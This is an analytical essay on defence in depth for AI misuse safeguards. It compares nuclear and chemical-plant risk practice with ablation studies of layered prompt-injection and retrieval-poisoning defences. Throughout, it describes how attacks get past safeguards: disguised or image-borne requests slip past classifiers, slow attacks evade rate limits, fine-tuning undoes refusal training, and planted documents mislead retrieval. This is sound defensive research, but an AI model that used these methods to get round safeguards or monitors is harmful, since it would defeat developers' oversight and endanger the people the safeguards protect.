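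In *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), the committee had already discussed how much protection is enough. It worried that people were using "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" to block changes that risk analyses supported. An attached paper by Sorensen, Apostolakis, Kress and Powers distinguishes two views of what extra layers are for.

On the *structuralist* view, designers ask what would happen if any given barrier failed, and they plan for that failure. They also balance efforts to prevent accidents, stop them early and limit their consequences. A plant therefore needs a containment building and an emergency plan, no matter how unlikely an accident seems.

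On the *rationalist* view, extra layers compensate for uncertainties and gaps in the risk analysis. Designers set numerical limits, calculate the risk, examine the uncertainties and add protection where the uncertainties are too large. They need fewer extra layers as they understand the risk better.

The two views can lead to different decisions about whether a plant needs a containment building. The committee notes that, on the rationalist view, a plant could conceivably meet the limit on large, early releases of radioactive material without one. A structuralist would require one anyway.

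The committee suggested setting limits on both the estimated risk and its uncertainty. If the uncertainty is too large, the designers must add protection or reduce the estimated risk. The further the estimate is below its limit, the more uncertainty they can accept. In the four-layer example, a developer might have to meet the limit of 0.005 even on the pessimistic estimate. All four layers would then be necessary again to meet the limit. Under the rationalist view, backups can therefore be necessary, but only if the developer can say how wrong its estimates might be.

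Some uncertainties aren't quantified. Fire risk analyses at the time left out smoke damage to equipment. The committee dealt with this by prescribing protection, such as barriers to stop smoke from spreading, without calculating its effect on the risk. A developer might likewise add a layer because its fault tree could have missed a route to harm. The new layer helps only if it covers that route and doesn't share the other layers' weaknesses. If a group has a 1 percent chance of finding a technique that defeats every text-reading safeguard, the risk stays at least 1 percent no matter how many such safeguards the developer adds.

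Sorensen and colleagues conclude that neither view offers a reliable way to tell when protection is sufficient. They propose using the structuralist view for the main lines of defence and the rationalist view for the details, although they expect the rationalist view to provide the stronger theoretical foundation in the long run. Estimates of AI risk are much less mature than nuclear estimates were in 1999, so AI developers have even more reason to adopt the structuralist view for now. For example, they could always require some means of preventing, detecting and responding to misuse.

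### How nuclear plants relax requirements

Sorensen and colleagues observed that regulators reacted less vigorously when a system proved superfluous than when they found a safety gap. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) gave plants a way to act on findings of low importance by creating the rule known as 10 CFR 50.69. The rule concerns "special treatment", which the NRC's *Guidelines for Categorizing Structures, Systems, and Components in Nuclear Power Plants* define as requirements that provide more assurance that equipment will do its job than normal industrial practice does.

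A plant that chooses to use the rule sorts its equipment into four risk-informed safety classes (RISC). "Safety-related" is the older legal category, while safety significance depends on what would happen if the equipment lost its function.

| | Safety-significant function | Function of low safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related equipment | RISC-1 | RISC-3 |
| Other equipment | RISC-2 | RISC-4 |

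For RISC-3 and RISC-4, the plant may drop requirements such as the nuclear quality-assurance programme and some in-service testing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* allows this only if the plant has a peer-reviewed risk analysis, considers common-cause failures and shows that any increase in risk would be small. A panel of experts must classify whole systems, so the plant can't pick out individual components. The plant must also review the classification at least once every two refuelling outages.

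The rule does not allow a plant to remove a backup. RISC-3 equipment must still be able to perform its safety function, and the plant must keep inspecting and testing it. The plant must also maintain defence in depth. A function counts as safety-significant if losing it could seriously weaken defence in depth, even if the estimated risk would hardly change. An AI developer could do the same with a layer that adds little to the others, keeping it running but spending less on testing and documenting it.

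### How an extra layer can add risk

Critics of redundancy argue that an extra layer can also make a system less safe. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that such measures could backfire. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises his three reasons:

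- **Common-mode failure:** One event can defeat all the layers at once.
- **Shirking:** People check less carefully when they know that others are checking too.
- **Overcompensation:** People who feel safer take more risks.

The common-mode problem with guards is that any of them might secretly work for the attackers. If one in 1,000 did, a site with 100 guards would have a 10 percent chance of employing at least one infiltrator, and a site with 200 would have an 18 percent chance.

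*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) illustrates a similar problem with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten failed engines explodes and destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster is 2.8 percent with two engines and 3.9 percent with four. The two extra engines almost eliminate the danger of losing all power, but each adds another chance of an explosion. Boeing used the same argument, with very different probabilities, to justify having only two engines on its 777.

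An AI safeguard could create a new route to harm in the same way. To monitor misuse, a developer might store conversations that contain dangerous information, and a thief could steal them without getting past refusal training or the classifier. If such thefts added more risk than the monitoring prevented, the monitoring's marginal contribution would be negative.

The team that trains refusals could shirk by neglecting difficult cases because it expects the classifier to catch them. Norman suspects that something similar contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, whose switches were apparently installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and he thinks fewer reviewers might have been more likely to find the error.

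Overcompensation can make an otherwise optional safeguard necessary. Suppose a developer adds a classifier that stops nine in ten misuse attempts, then relaxes its access rules so that ten times as many malicious users get in. The expected number of successful attempts is the same as before. If the developer later removed the classifier but kept the looser rules, that number would rise tenfold. The classifier may then be necessary to keep risk below the threshold, but only because the developer relaxed the access rules after adding it.

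Others have questioned how often Sagan's mechanisms cause harm. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a site that keeps hiring guards until people feel secure. Infiltration eventually made security worse, and shirking added to the decline. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself but left the site more vulnerable to infiltration. The decline depends partly on assuming that the site's capacity to control its guards does not grow with their number. Ghaffarzadegan also summarises several replies to Sagan. Yellman thought Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, because one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. The same objection applies to an AI safeguard that could not prevent the harm if the other layers failed.

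The sociologist Charles Perrow thought the main problem was complexity. Each added part can interact with the others in ways that nobody planned. If the parts are tightly linked, trouble can spread before the operators understand it. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) recounts one of his examples, the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

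Dulac and colleagues find Perrow's criticism of redundancy compelling, but they reject his conclusion that accidents in such systems are inevitable. Engineers can often make a system safer by removing a hazard or simplifying the design. They add that redundancy protects against random failures but not design errors. In most accidents involving software, the software did what its programmers intended, but they had misunderstood what it needed to do.

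The closest AI equivalent to removing a hazard is filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users can get around the filtering by supplying the missing knowledge in a conversation or through further training. Much of the material also has beneficial uses in medicine and science. Filtering may therefore reduce reliance on the other safeguards, but it doesn't replace them.

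### What counts as an independent layer?

Downer mainly criticizes redundancy as a way to prove that a system is reliable. Engineers multiply the failure probabilities of redundant components, which lets them claim levels of reliability that they could never demonstrate in a laboratory. But they must first show that the failures are independent, and measuring how often the components fail together would require the long tests that the multiplication was supposed to avoid.

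Engineers try to make failures more independent by building the backup differently from the original. Downer reports that in experiments, systems with such backups were safer than systems with identical ones, but less safe than they would have been if failures were fully independent. Aviation regulators can also rely on the records of earlier, similar aircraft. AI developers have no comparable record, so a claim that a risk is below one in ten million would depend much more on multiplying the layers' failure probabilities.

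Chemical plants and refineries use a method called layer of protection analysis. The analyst takes one accident scenario, estimates how often it would begin, and multiplies this frequency by the probability that each protective layer fails when needed. The method has explicit rules about which safeguards the analyst may include in this calculation. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in such plants, includes guidance on the method.

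Suppose a control fault that could burst a vessel occurs once in ten years. Operators fail to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and a relief valve fails one time in 100. The vessel would then burst once in 10,000 years. If the company accepts at most one burst in 100,000 years, it needs another layer that fails no more than one time in ten, such as an automatic shutdown. If the shutdown system just meets this requirement, all three layers are necessary to stay within the company's limit, because the company added only as much protection as it needed.

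The analyst may count a safeguard only if it is an independent protection layer. The exact wording of the tests varies, but they usually include these:

- **Specific:** Engineers designed the layer to prevent the harm in this scenario.
- **Effective:** It can act in time and with enough force to stop the harm.
- **Independent:** It works regardless of what started the scenario and whether other layers have failed.
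- **Dependable:** It fails no more than one time in ten when needed.
- **Auditable:** People can test it and check its records regularly.

The table gives a rough assessment of three AI safeguards against misuse by a customer who wants help with a biological weapon.

| Test | Refusal training | Real-time classifier | Monitoring and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Partly, because it covers many harms | Yes, if developers built it for this harm | Partly, because it covers many harms |
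| Effective | Yes, if the model refuses before giving useful help | Yes, if it blocks the answer before delivery | Only if the response comes before the user has enough help |
| Independent | Doubtful, because a disguised request may also fool the classifier | Doubtful, because a disguised request may also fool the model | No, if it depends on the classifier's alerts |
| Dependable | Doubtful against skilled attackers | Possible, but it needs testing against sustained attacks | Depends on how quickly staff respond |
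| Auditable | Partly, through test requests | Yes, through test requests and records of what it scanned | Yes, through planted cases of misuse |

The classifier comes closest to passing, but none of the three clearly passes every test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that attackers who can train the model further can sometimes undo refusal training with a few dozen harmful examples. Refusal training would also fail the independence test if the danger came from the model's own misaligned behaviour. In a chemical plant, a controller whose fault starts an accident doesn't count as protection against that accident. By the same reasoning, a model's trained habits shouldn't count as protection against a failure of that training.

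Monitoring is similar to having an operator respond to an alarm. An analyst can count that response as a safeguard only if the operator has enough time to act after the alarm sounds. Monitoring might therefore stop someone who needs weeks of help from an AI, but it would do little against someone who needs only one answer.

Dependability is also harder to establish for AI. A relief valve usually fails because of wear or a defect, so past tests are a reasonable guide to its future performance. But attackers look for requests that a classifier will miss and share what works. A classifier that stopped nine in ten of last year's attacks may stop far fewer of this year's, so developers need to keep testing it against new attacks.

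If two safeguards are not independent, the usual practice is to count only one of them. The earlier two-layer example assumed that refusal training and the classifier were independent when it calculated that only one attempt in 1,000 got past both. If the developer can't show independence, it should count only the classifier and assume that one in 100 gets through. The developer can still keep refusal training, which may stop some attacks, just as plants keep safeguards that their analyses don't count. But to show that refusal training is necessary for the threshold, the developer would have to measure how often the model refuses requests that the classifier misses.

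## What does switching off a layer reveal, and what does it hide?

A developer can measure what refusal training adds to a classifier by running the same attacks with and without that training. This is an ablation, an experiment in which researchers disable or alter one part of a system and measure what changes. The result is harder to interpret than it looks because it depends on which other layers are running and on what happens to the requests that the missing layer would have handled. Some layers are also hard or unsafe to ablate. Refusal training can't be switched off, so the developer needs a separately trained model without it, and leaving model weights unprotected as a test would risk their theft.

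Many published ablations of layered defences concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, such as a document or a tool's output. These defences are much smaller than a frontier developer's stack, but researchers can switch their layers on and off and inspect every decision.

### Five ways to measure a layer

Suppose two filters each block the same 90 of every 100 attacks. The other ten succeed whether the developer runs one filter or both. Researchers could measure what each filter contributes in five ways:

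- Remove it from the full stack.
- Test it alone.
- Add the layers one at a time in a fixed order.
- Test every combination of layers.
- Average its contribution over every order in which the layers could be added, which gives its Shapley value.

Testing every combination provides the data for all the other methods. Here, 100 attacks get through with both filters off, and 10 get through with either or both on. The table shows how many blocked attacks each method would attribute to each filter.

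| Method | Filter A | Filter B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one filter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test each alone | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Add A, then B | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Add B, then A | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Shapley value | 45 | 45 | 90 |

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper on how to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) uses it to work out how much each type of attack contributes when developers train a model on attacks. The same formula works for safeguards. If P is the set of layers that come before layer *i* in a given order, then:

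Shapley value of *i* = average over all orders of [R(P) − R(P with *i*)]

The values always add up to the full reduction in risk, which makes them a fair way to share out credit, but they don't show whether a layer is necessary. Each filter in the example gets credit for 45 blocked attacks, yet dropping either one alone would let no extra attacks through, and dropping both would let through 90 more.

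Removing a layer measures its marginal contribution, as defined earlier, so it is the right test of whether the layer is necessary to meet the threshold. To find out whether a layer is relevant, researchers have to test every combination of layers, because a layer is relevant if adding it to any combination of the others makes a difference. Both filters are relevant here, although neither has a marginal contribution. But testing every combination of ten layers takes 1,024 runs, while removing them one at a time takes 11.

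Adding layers in order also takes little testing, but it measures each layer in only one position. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a final check of the model's answers stopped about 60 percent of the attacks that had passed two earlier layers. That figure doesn't show how many attacks the check would stop without the earlier layers, or whether the earlier layers would still be worth having once the check was in place.

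### What every combination can show

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) tested all eight combinations of three layers around a customer-support chatbot. One layer screens what users type. Another labels each piece of text by its source and tells the model which sources may give it instructions. The third checks the model's answers. Averaged over three models, 71.4 percent of attacks succeeded with no defence and 11.3 percent with all three layers. The table gives each layer's contribution in percentage points, with Shapley values calculated from the success rates of the eight combinations.

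| Layer | Removed from the full stack | Tested alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input screening | 11.1 | 27.2 | 18.1 |
| Source labels | 15.4 | 19.6 | 16.5 |
| Answer checks | 20.2 | 32.8 | 25.5 |
| Sum | 46.7 | 79.6 | 60.1 |

Input screening helps more than source labels when each is used alone, but removing it from the full stack does less damage than removing source labels. A developer who can use only one of the two should therefore choose input screening, while one who already has all three layers and must remove one should remove input screening.

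The paper concludes that layering is "necessary, not just beneficial", but it doesn't set a limit for acceptable risk. If the limit were a 20 percent success rate, all three layers would be necessary, because the best pair lets through 22.4 percent. With a limit of 25 percent, input screening would be unnecessary.

The paper also says that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual ones. Its figures contradict this, since the layers remove a total of 79.6 points when tested separately but only 60.1 together. A better claim is that the three layers together block more attacks than they would if each let through the same fraction regardless of the others. Under that assumption, 17.3 percent of attacks would get past all three, but the measured rate was lower.

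A layer's contribution can depend on the model as well as on the other layers. *NRT-Bench* (2026) attacked AI agents that operate simulated control rooms. In one setting, a set of guardrails lowered the attack success rate by 16.7 points when GPT-5.4 mini ran the agents and raised it by 9.8 points when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. The paper suggests that the guardrails react only to structured output, such as formal requests for action, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 produced more of its harmful output as ordinary prose. That could explain why the guardrails helped less, but not why attacks succeeded more often. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that an ablation result from one model will hold for a newer one.

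### When an early layer leaves nothing to test

If the first layer stops every attack in a test, no attack reaches the later layers. Saidi (2026), in *MutMem*, encountered this with a memory system for AI agents. The system keeps everything it stores and attaches signed labels to passages it flags as possibly false. For each of 100 questions, Saidi planted five false passages that supported a wrong answer, then added three defences in order and counted how often a planted passage appeared among the five passages the system retrieved.

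| Defences running | Questions with a planted passage retrieved | Correct answers under attack | Correct answers without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 40 | 71 |
| Stored labels | 0 | 65 | 68 |
| Labels and a check at the time of the question | 0 | 71 | 68 |
| Labels, check and withholding of suspect passages | 0 | 69 | 69 |

The stored labels removed every planted passage from the results. The check at the time of the question then made no difference to what the system retrieved. The last defence withholds marked passages from the model, but there were none left to withhold. Saidi distinguishes the check, which ran and changed nothing, from the withholding step, which the test gave no information about.

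Correct answers under attack rose from 65 to 71 when Saidi added the check, but the increase must come from random variation in the model's answers, because the model received exactly the same prompts in both configurations. If the ablation had reported only the final answers, readers could have wrongly attributed the six-point increase to the check.

To measure the effect of withholding, Saidi would have needed a configuration in which marked passages reached that step. He would also have needed new attacks to show how well the labels work in general, because he had used the same 100 questions to tune the detector that assigns them. If new attacks got past the detector, the later layers might matter a great deal.

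*RAGuard* (2026) retrains the search component and adds a filter that removes suspicious documents. The filter alone reduced measured attack success to zero, while the retraining alone left it at 7.2 percent. With the filter running, the retraining can't reduce attack success any further, so its only visible benefit is that the search ranks useful documents higher. The retraining might still stop attacks that the filter misses, but the test contained none.

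A safety case that reports such a result could easily understate or overstate the layer's contribution. A developer who reads that removing the layer made no difference might drop a useful backup, and a reviewer who reads that all three layers were running and no attack succeeded might conclude that all three had worked.

### When the wrong safeguard gets the credit

An ablation can also make a layer look effective against threats it does nothing about. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested four configurations of a simulated AI application, using five categories from a list of the main risks of such applications by OWASP, a software security non-profit. One configuration had no defences, one had only a filter that refuses requests containing suspicious phrases, and one had only usage limits (a cap on the length of answers, a list of permitted models and a maximum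 of five requests a second). The fourth, the full stack, combined the filter and the usage limits with a login requirement for the application's tools and a scrubber that removes confidential data. An automated scanner then counted the weaknesses it found.

| Category | No defences | Filter only | Usage limits only | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
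| Excessive access to tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of the developer's instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive use of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

Usage limits seem to be the best single defence only because the scanner sent its requests so quickly. It exceeded the rate limit, and the application then rejected every request, whether or not it contained a jailbreak, which eliminated four of the five categories. In a separate test with 60 attacks, Maiorano sent the requests more slowly, as a patient attacker would, and the usage limits blocked none of them.

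With the filter on, the scanner found no jailbreaks, but the filter blocked only four of 20 jailbreak attempts in the larger test and five of 100 reworded ones.

Maiorano concludes that only the full stack prevents excessive access to tools. The four configurations can't establish this, because he didn't test the login requirement alone, and it might have been enough. They also provide no evidence about the scrubber, because usage limits alone had already reduced disclosure of sensitive information to zero, leaving the scrubber nothing to remove.

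In another test, Maiorano put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the filter, and the block rate did not change. He concludes that the model's own training added no measurable protection. However, the test counted a request as blocked only if the application returned the filter's stock phrase or an error code, so it could have missed refusals in the model's own words.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, show how to count refusals by the filter and by the model separately. When a guardrail blocks a request, the system sends a fixed message and never passes the request to the model. Researchers can therefore count the fixed messages first and then look for refusals among the model's own answers. The guardrail's share of all refusals varied widely with what it could read:

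- It was 0 percent when the harmful request came in an image and the guardrail could read only text.
- It was 41 to 45 percent when the guardrail read disguised requests as the attacker had sent them.
- It was 99 percent when the researchers gave the guardrail the plain request behind the disguise, which no real guardrail would see.

A guardrail can block almost every harmful request and still add few refusals to those the model would make alone. In one comparison, an image-reading guardrail blocked 99 of 100 harmful requests, and the system as a whole refused all 100. With a text-only guardrail, which blocked none of them, the model still refused 91, so the image-reading guardrail added only about nine refusals. With Pixtral 12B, a model that answers many such requests, the same image-reading guardrail cut attack success from 60 percent to 2 percent.

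Removing one part can also disable another. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) removed safety modules from an autonomous agent one at a time and predicted that each removal would expose the agent only to the attack that module was meant to stop. But removing a module called the governor also raised the success rate of a different attack from 0 to 97 percent. The module meant to stop that attack was still in place, but it relied on the governor to enforce its protection. An analyst who treated the two modules as separate basic events in a fault tree would have missed this dependency.

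### What happens to the traffic of a deleted stage

Many defences send a request to the stage that uses the most resources only if earlier stages are unsure about it. Researchers who delete this stage must decide what to do with the requests it would have judged. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) found that this decision can matter more than the stage itself.

In a sample of 19 layered defences against prompt injection, 16 had evaluations that measured components' contributions by removing or isolating them. Only one clearly stated what happened to a deleted stage's traffic. None reported what share of the traffic reaching a later stage was attacks. The sample is not a systematic review, but it includes several well-known designs and suggests that the omission is common.

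Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then experimented on BARBICAN, a gateway from their own research group that sits between an AI agent and the outside tools it uses. Fixed rules catch obvious attacks, and a further stage scores how closely a text resembles known attack types. Borderline cases go to a classifier called the arbitrator. BARBICAN is fail-closed, which means it blocks anything still unresolved.

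The benchmark had 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. In normal operation, BARBICAN blocked 10,084 attacks and 520 harmless prompts. It sent 7,453 prompts to the arbitrator. The researchers compared three ways of deleting the arbitrator.

| What happens to the arbitrator's prompts | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| The gateway allows them, subject to later checks | 674 |
| They stay unresolved, without a verdict | 135 |
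| The gateway treats them as malicious, its normal fallback when the arbitrator is unavailable | 12 |

When the gateway allowed the prompts, a later check still blocked 6,767 of them. The other 686 got through, compared with 12 in normal operation, a difference of 674. A standard ablation table would count almost all of these as attacks that the arbitrator had caught. With the fallback, the same arbitrator appears to contribute 56 times less.

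### Fixing the verdict instead

Deleting the arbitrator removes its judgement, but also changes the rules that apply to the prompts. To separate these effects, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş used constant substitution. They left the arbitrator in place, sent it the same prompts and kept all the other rules, but replaced its verdict with the same answer every time.

Fixing the verdict at "malicious" changed 12 decisions, all for the better, because each one stopped an attack that the arbitrator had been releasing. Another 140 decisions changed when the verdict was fixed at "harmless", all for the worse. The two fixed verdicts therefore led to different decisions on 152 prompts, so the arbitrator's answer could matter for at most about 2 percent of the 7,453 prompts it received.

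The researchers call these 152 prompts the admissible set. The gateway releases a prompt only if the arbitrator judges it "harmless" and a separate rule also permits it, and the admissible set contains the prompts that the rule permits. The gateway blocks every other prompt whatever the arbitrator decides, so two versions of the arbitrator can produce different results only inside the set, however much they differ in quality.

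The composition of the set limits how much a good arbitrator can help:

- Compared with always answering "malicious", an arbitrator can gain at most one correct decision for each harmless prompt in the set.
- Compared with always answering "harmless", it can gain at most one for each attack in the set.
- Compared with the better of the two fixed answers, it can gain at most the smaller of these numbers.

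For example, suppose a stage receives 100 prompts and can release 20 of them, of which 5 are harmless and 15 are attacks. A perfect classifier gets all 20 right, only five more than always answering "malicious". In BARBICAN, all 152 prompts were attacks, so a perfect arbitrator could only have matched the fixed answer "malicious". The real one did slightly worse.

The bound relies on three assumptions. The rules for releasing a prompt must use only the verdict and not, for instance, the classifier's confidence. Decisions about prompts that never reach the stage must not depend on it. The system's decision on one prompt must not affect how it handles the next. One rule in BARBICAN breaks the last assumption because it tracks users' reputations, but this rule never applied in normal operation and changed at most one decision in the other tests of the arbitrator.

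On this benchmark, BARBICAN needs its rule of blocking unresolved prompts but not the classifier that judges them. A safety case that listed the arbitrator as a layer and cited the deletion result of 674 would credit the classifier with the rule's effect.

The benchmark contains a far higher share of attacks than ordinary traffic would. Attacks made up 96.8 percent of the prompts that reached the arbitrator. Only 237 were harmless, and the arbitrator released none of them. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, and attacks and harmless prompts each reached the arbitrator at the same rates as in the benchmark, about 97 percent of the prompts reaching it would be harmless. A good arbitrator could then release many harmless prompts, but only if the release rule let its "harmless" verdicts take effect.

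### Repairing or replacing the stage

Two further experiments, a repair and a transplant, tested whether a better arbitrator would improve the system. In a repair, researchers fix a fault in a component and leave everything else unchanged. In a transplant, they replace the component with one they have tested separately.

The arbitrator was faulty because a wrong setting garbled the text before the classifier read it. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş measured the arbitrator's quality by how often it gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure. The repair raised the arbitrator's score from 0.39 to 0.86, but the gateway as a whole became slightly worse and caught 41 fewer attacks.

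This happened because the repaired classifier labelled prompts "harmless" about twice as often. Nearly every prompt it received was an attack, so 93 percent of those it labelled harmless were attacks, even though more "harmless" labels would normally be a good sign in a classifier that had flagged too many harmless prompts. The gateway released 53 of these attacks, up from 12, and none of the harmless prompts that the repaired classifier now labelled correctly.

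For the transplant, the researchers used Prompt Guard 2, a public classifier that was even better at classifying these prompts. The transplant changed only 16 of the gateway's 25,000 decisions. Prompt Guard 2 correctly classified 202 prompts as harmless, but the gateway still blocked all of them.

Putting Prompt Guard 2 instead in the earlier stage that decides which prompts are borderline changed 1,015 decisions. The gateway caught more attacks and blocked fewer harmless prompts. But a good component in an influential position doesn't always help. With Prompt Guard 2 in both positions, the share of attacks caught fell from 81 to 76 percent, because the new scores allowed the gateway to act on many more wrong "harmless" verdicts.

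These results show that a developer can't establish a layer's value just by citing its accuracy on a separate test. The layer's verdicts also have to affect what the system does.

### Does the result hold elsewhere?

BARBICAN is one system, and its developers chose which experiments to run on it. To check the result on publicly available components, they simulated a second gateway from recorded classifier scores. In this gateway, Prompt Guard 2 blocks prompts with high scores, allows those with low scores and refers the rest to Llama Guard 3.

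In this gateway the second classifier was useful. Of the 3,541 prompts it received, 48 percent were attacks, and it could release 2,009, including 1,231 harmless ones. It made 972 more correct decisions than always answering "malicious" would have, and 519 more than always answering "harmless". Deleting it changed 2,253 decisions if the gateway allowed its prompts and 1,288 if the gateway blocked them. These two counts differ by a factor of less than two, instead of 56.

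The researchers then changed which range of scores counted as borderline. When at least 97 percent of the referred prompts were attacks, even a perfect classifier could have made at most 80 more correct decisions out of 3,000 than the better fixed verdict. Under the most permissive release rule, real classifiers at their usual settings made several hundred fewer correct decisions than that fixed verdict. Adjusting them to the traffic removed this loss but could not raise the limit on what a classifier could gain.

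Deleting a stage therefore gives a reasonable picture of its contribution if the stage receives a balanced mix of traffic and can act on its verdicts. The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence that deletion can mislead. Most of the 25,000 prompts came from the research group's own generator, and the prompts from other sources did not produce a balanced mix.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also found the problem in SafeHarness, a defence that other researchers had built. SafeHarness runs a language model only after a pattern match has flagged the text, and it keeps the flag if either detects an attack, so the language model's verdict can never remove the flag. The model also rewrites the text that the agent receives, which may be useful, but the study did not measure this.

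### An automatic check

A layer can lose its influence through a change somewhere else in the system. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş therefore designed a check that could run every time developers change the software. They adapted it from a method in which programmers plant bugs to see whether their tests detect them. In this check, the planted bug is a layer that always gives the same verdict or gives random ones.

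The check runs the benchmark once normally and once with the stage's verdict fixed at "harmless". From these two runs it can also calculate the result for a fixed "malicious" verdict. It flags the stage unless the real verdicts do significantly better than both fixed ones. If the stage can release enough harmless prompts (at least 25 in the study), the check also compares it with random verdicts. Developers can keep a flagged stage, but they have to declare it redundant.

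The researchers planted four kinds of fault in 42 versions of the simulated gateway. They compared their check with two common alternatives, a test for a significant drop in the whole system's accuracy and a monitor of the classifier's own accuracy. The table shows how many of the 42 faults each method detected.

| Planted fault | Fixed-verdict check | Test of the whole system | Monitor of the classifier |
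|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's scores are reversed | 31 | 31 | 36 |
| Noise drowns out most of the scores | 29 | 32 | 36 |
| "Harmless" verdicts no longer release anything | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| The classifier's threshold shifts | 8 | 15 | 0 |

The monitor is best at finding a faulty classifier, but only the fixed-verdict check reliably finds a working classifier whose verdicts have no effect. That fault matters most to a claim that a layer is necessary, and the monitor can't detect it because nothing is wrong with the classifier.

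BARBICAN's history shows how an improvement can cause such a fault. An earlier version stored examples from the benchmark in its memory of known attacks and wrongly blocked 65 percent of harmless prompts. At that point the arbitrator could release 4,735 prompts, of which 3,309 were harmless. The developers then cleaned up the memory, which cut the share of harmless prompts blocked to 4 percent but also left the arbitrator no harmless prompts to release. Earlier evidence that the arbitrator mattered would then no longer have applied.

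### What an ablation has to report

To interpret an ablation, a reader first needs to know what happened to the inputs that the disabled stage would have handled. Of the 19 defences in the sample, only *ADR* (2026), a system that monitors AI agents in companies, makes this clear. When its researchers removed the stage that sorts events, they sent every event to the next stage, which is more thorough and more expensive. That experiment measures how sorting affects cost and accuracy. The stage would have looked far more important if they had let the unsorted events through unexamined. For a safety case, the most useful ablation is usually the one that reproduces what the system would do if the stage failed.

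The report should also state how many requests reached the stage, how many of them were attacks, and for how many the stage's verdict could have changed the outcome. These counts would have shown that a defence in MutMem went unused and that the arbitrator in BARBICAN could not affect the outcome. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend running both fixed verdicts alongside every deletion, which adds only two runs.

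Finally, the report needs to cover harmless requests, because a layer can stop attacks by stopping almost everything. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a thesis, tested an AI system that answers questions about building regulations from a collection of official documents. An attacker plants documents with false values. The thesis tested every combination of three layers: one filters the documents the system retrieves, one corrects its map of the relations between facts, and one acts when the model writes its answer. The table gives results for four of the eight combinations, in percent.

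| Layers running | Attacks that succeed | Correct answers under attack | Correct answers without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 42.1 | 89.7 |
| Document filter | 2.3 | 85.7 | 92.3 |
| Answer layer | 4.6 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| Document filter and answer layer | 0.0 | 19.4 | 32.1 |

No attack succeeded against the combination in the last row. But the answer layer alone refused 72 percent of the questions under attack, and a system could meet the thesis's target for attack success by refusing questions. The document filter came close to the same attack success rate without refusing any.

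Refusals also make the filter's contribution look smaller. The filter raised correct answers under attack by 43.5 points when it worked alone, but by only 9.7 beside the other two layers. It removed false documents as well as it did alone, but the answer layer refused most questions, so the better documents often went unused. The layer that corrects relations added 2.8 points alone and subtracted 2.8 beside the other two. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 7 points or more, so the results don't establish whether that layer helps or harms.

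A layer can slow down harmless requests or make them more expensive without blocking them. In *Spider-Sense* (2026), which screens the actions of AI agents, removing a quick first filter barely affected safety but made the system much less efficient. A safety case could accurately describe such a filter as useful but unnecessary for safety.

A test must also include harmless requests that the layer might wrongly stop. The document filter in the thesis accepts only files on an approved list, and every genuine file in the main experiment was on it, so the filter could not wrongly block any of them. The thesis therefore added a genuine amendment to the regulations that wasn't on the list, along with 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 17 correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was on the list and three when the amendment was absent. The filter had blocked the amendment's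 text, but this didn't lower the score because the content still reached the model through descriptions in the system's map of relations. False documents might be able to reach the model the same way.

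## Do the layers fail on the same inputs?

An ablation measures what a layer adds against the attacks in one test. Multiplying the layers' separate failure rates, as in the earlier examples, correctly estimates the risk of the whole stack only if the layers fail independently. If they tend to miss the same requests, more attacks get through than estimated.

### How correlation changes the result

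Suppose two layers check the same requests. The first misses a fraction p₁ of the harmful ones and the second misses a fraction p₂. The fraction that both miss is:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is zero if the layers fail independently and positive if they tend to miss the same requests.

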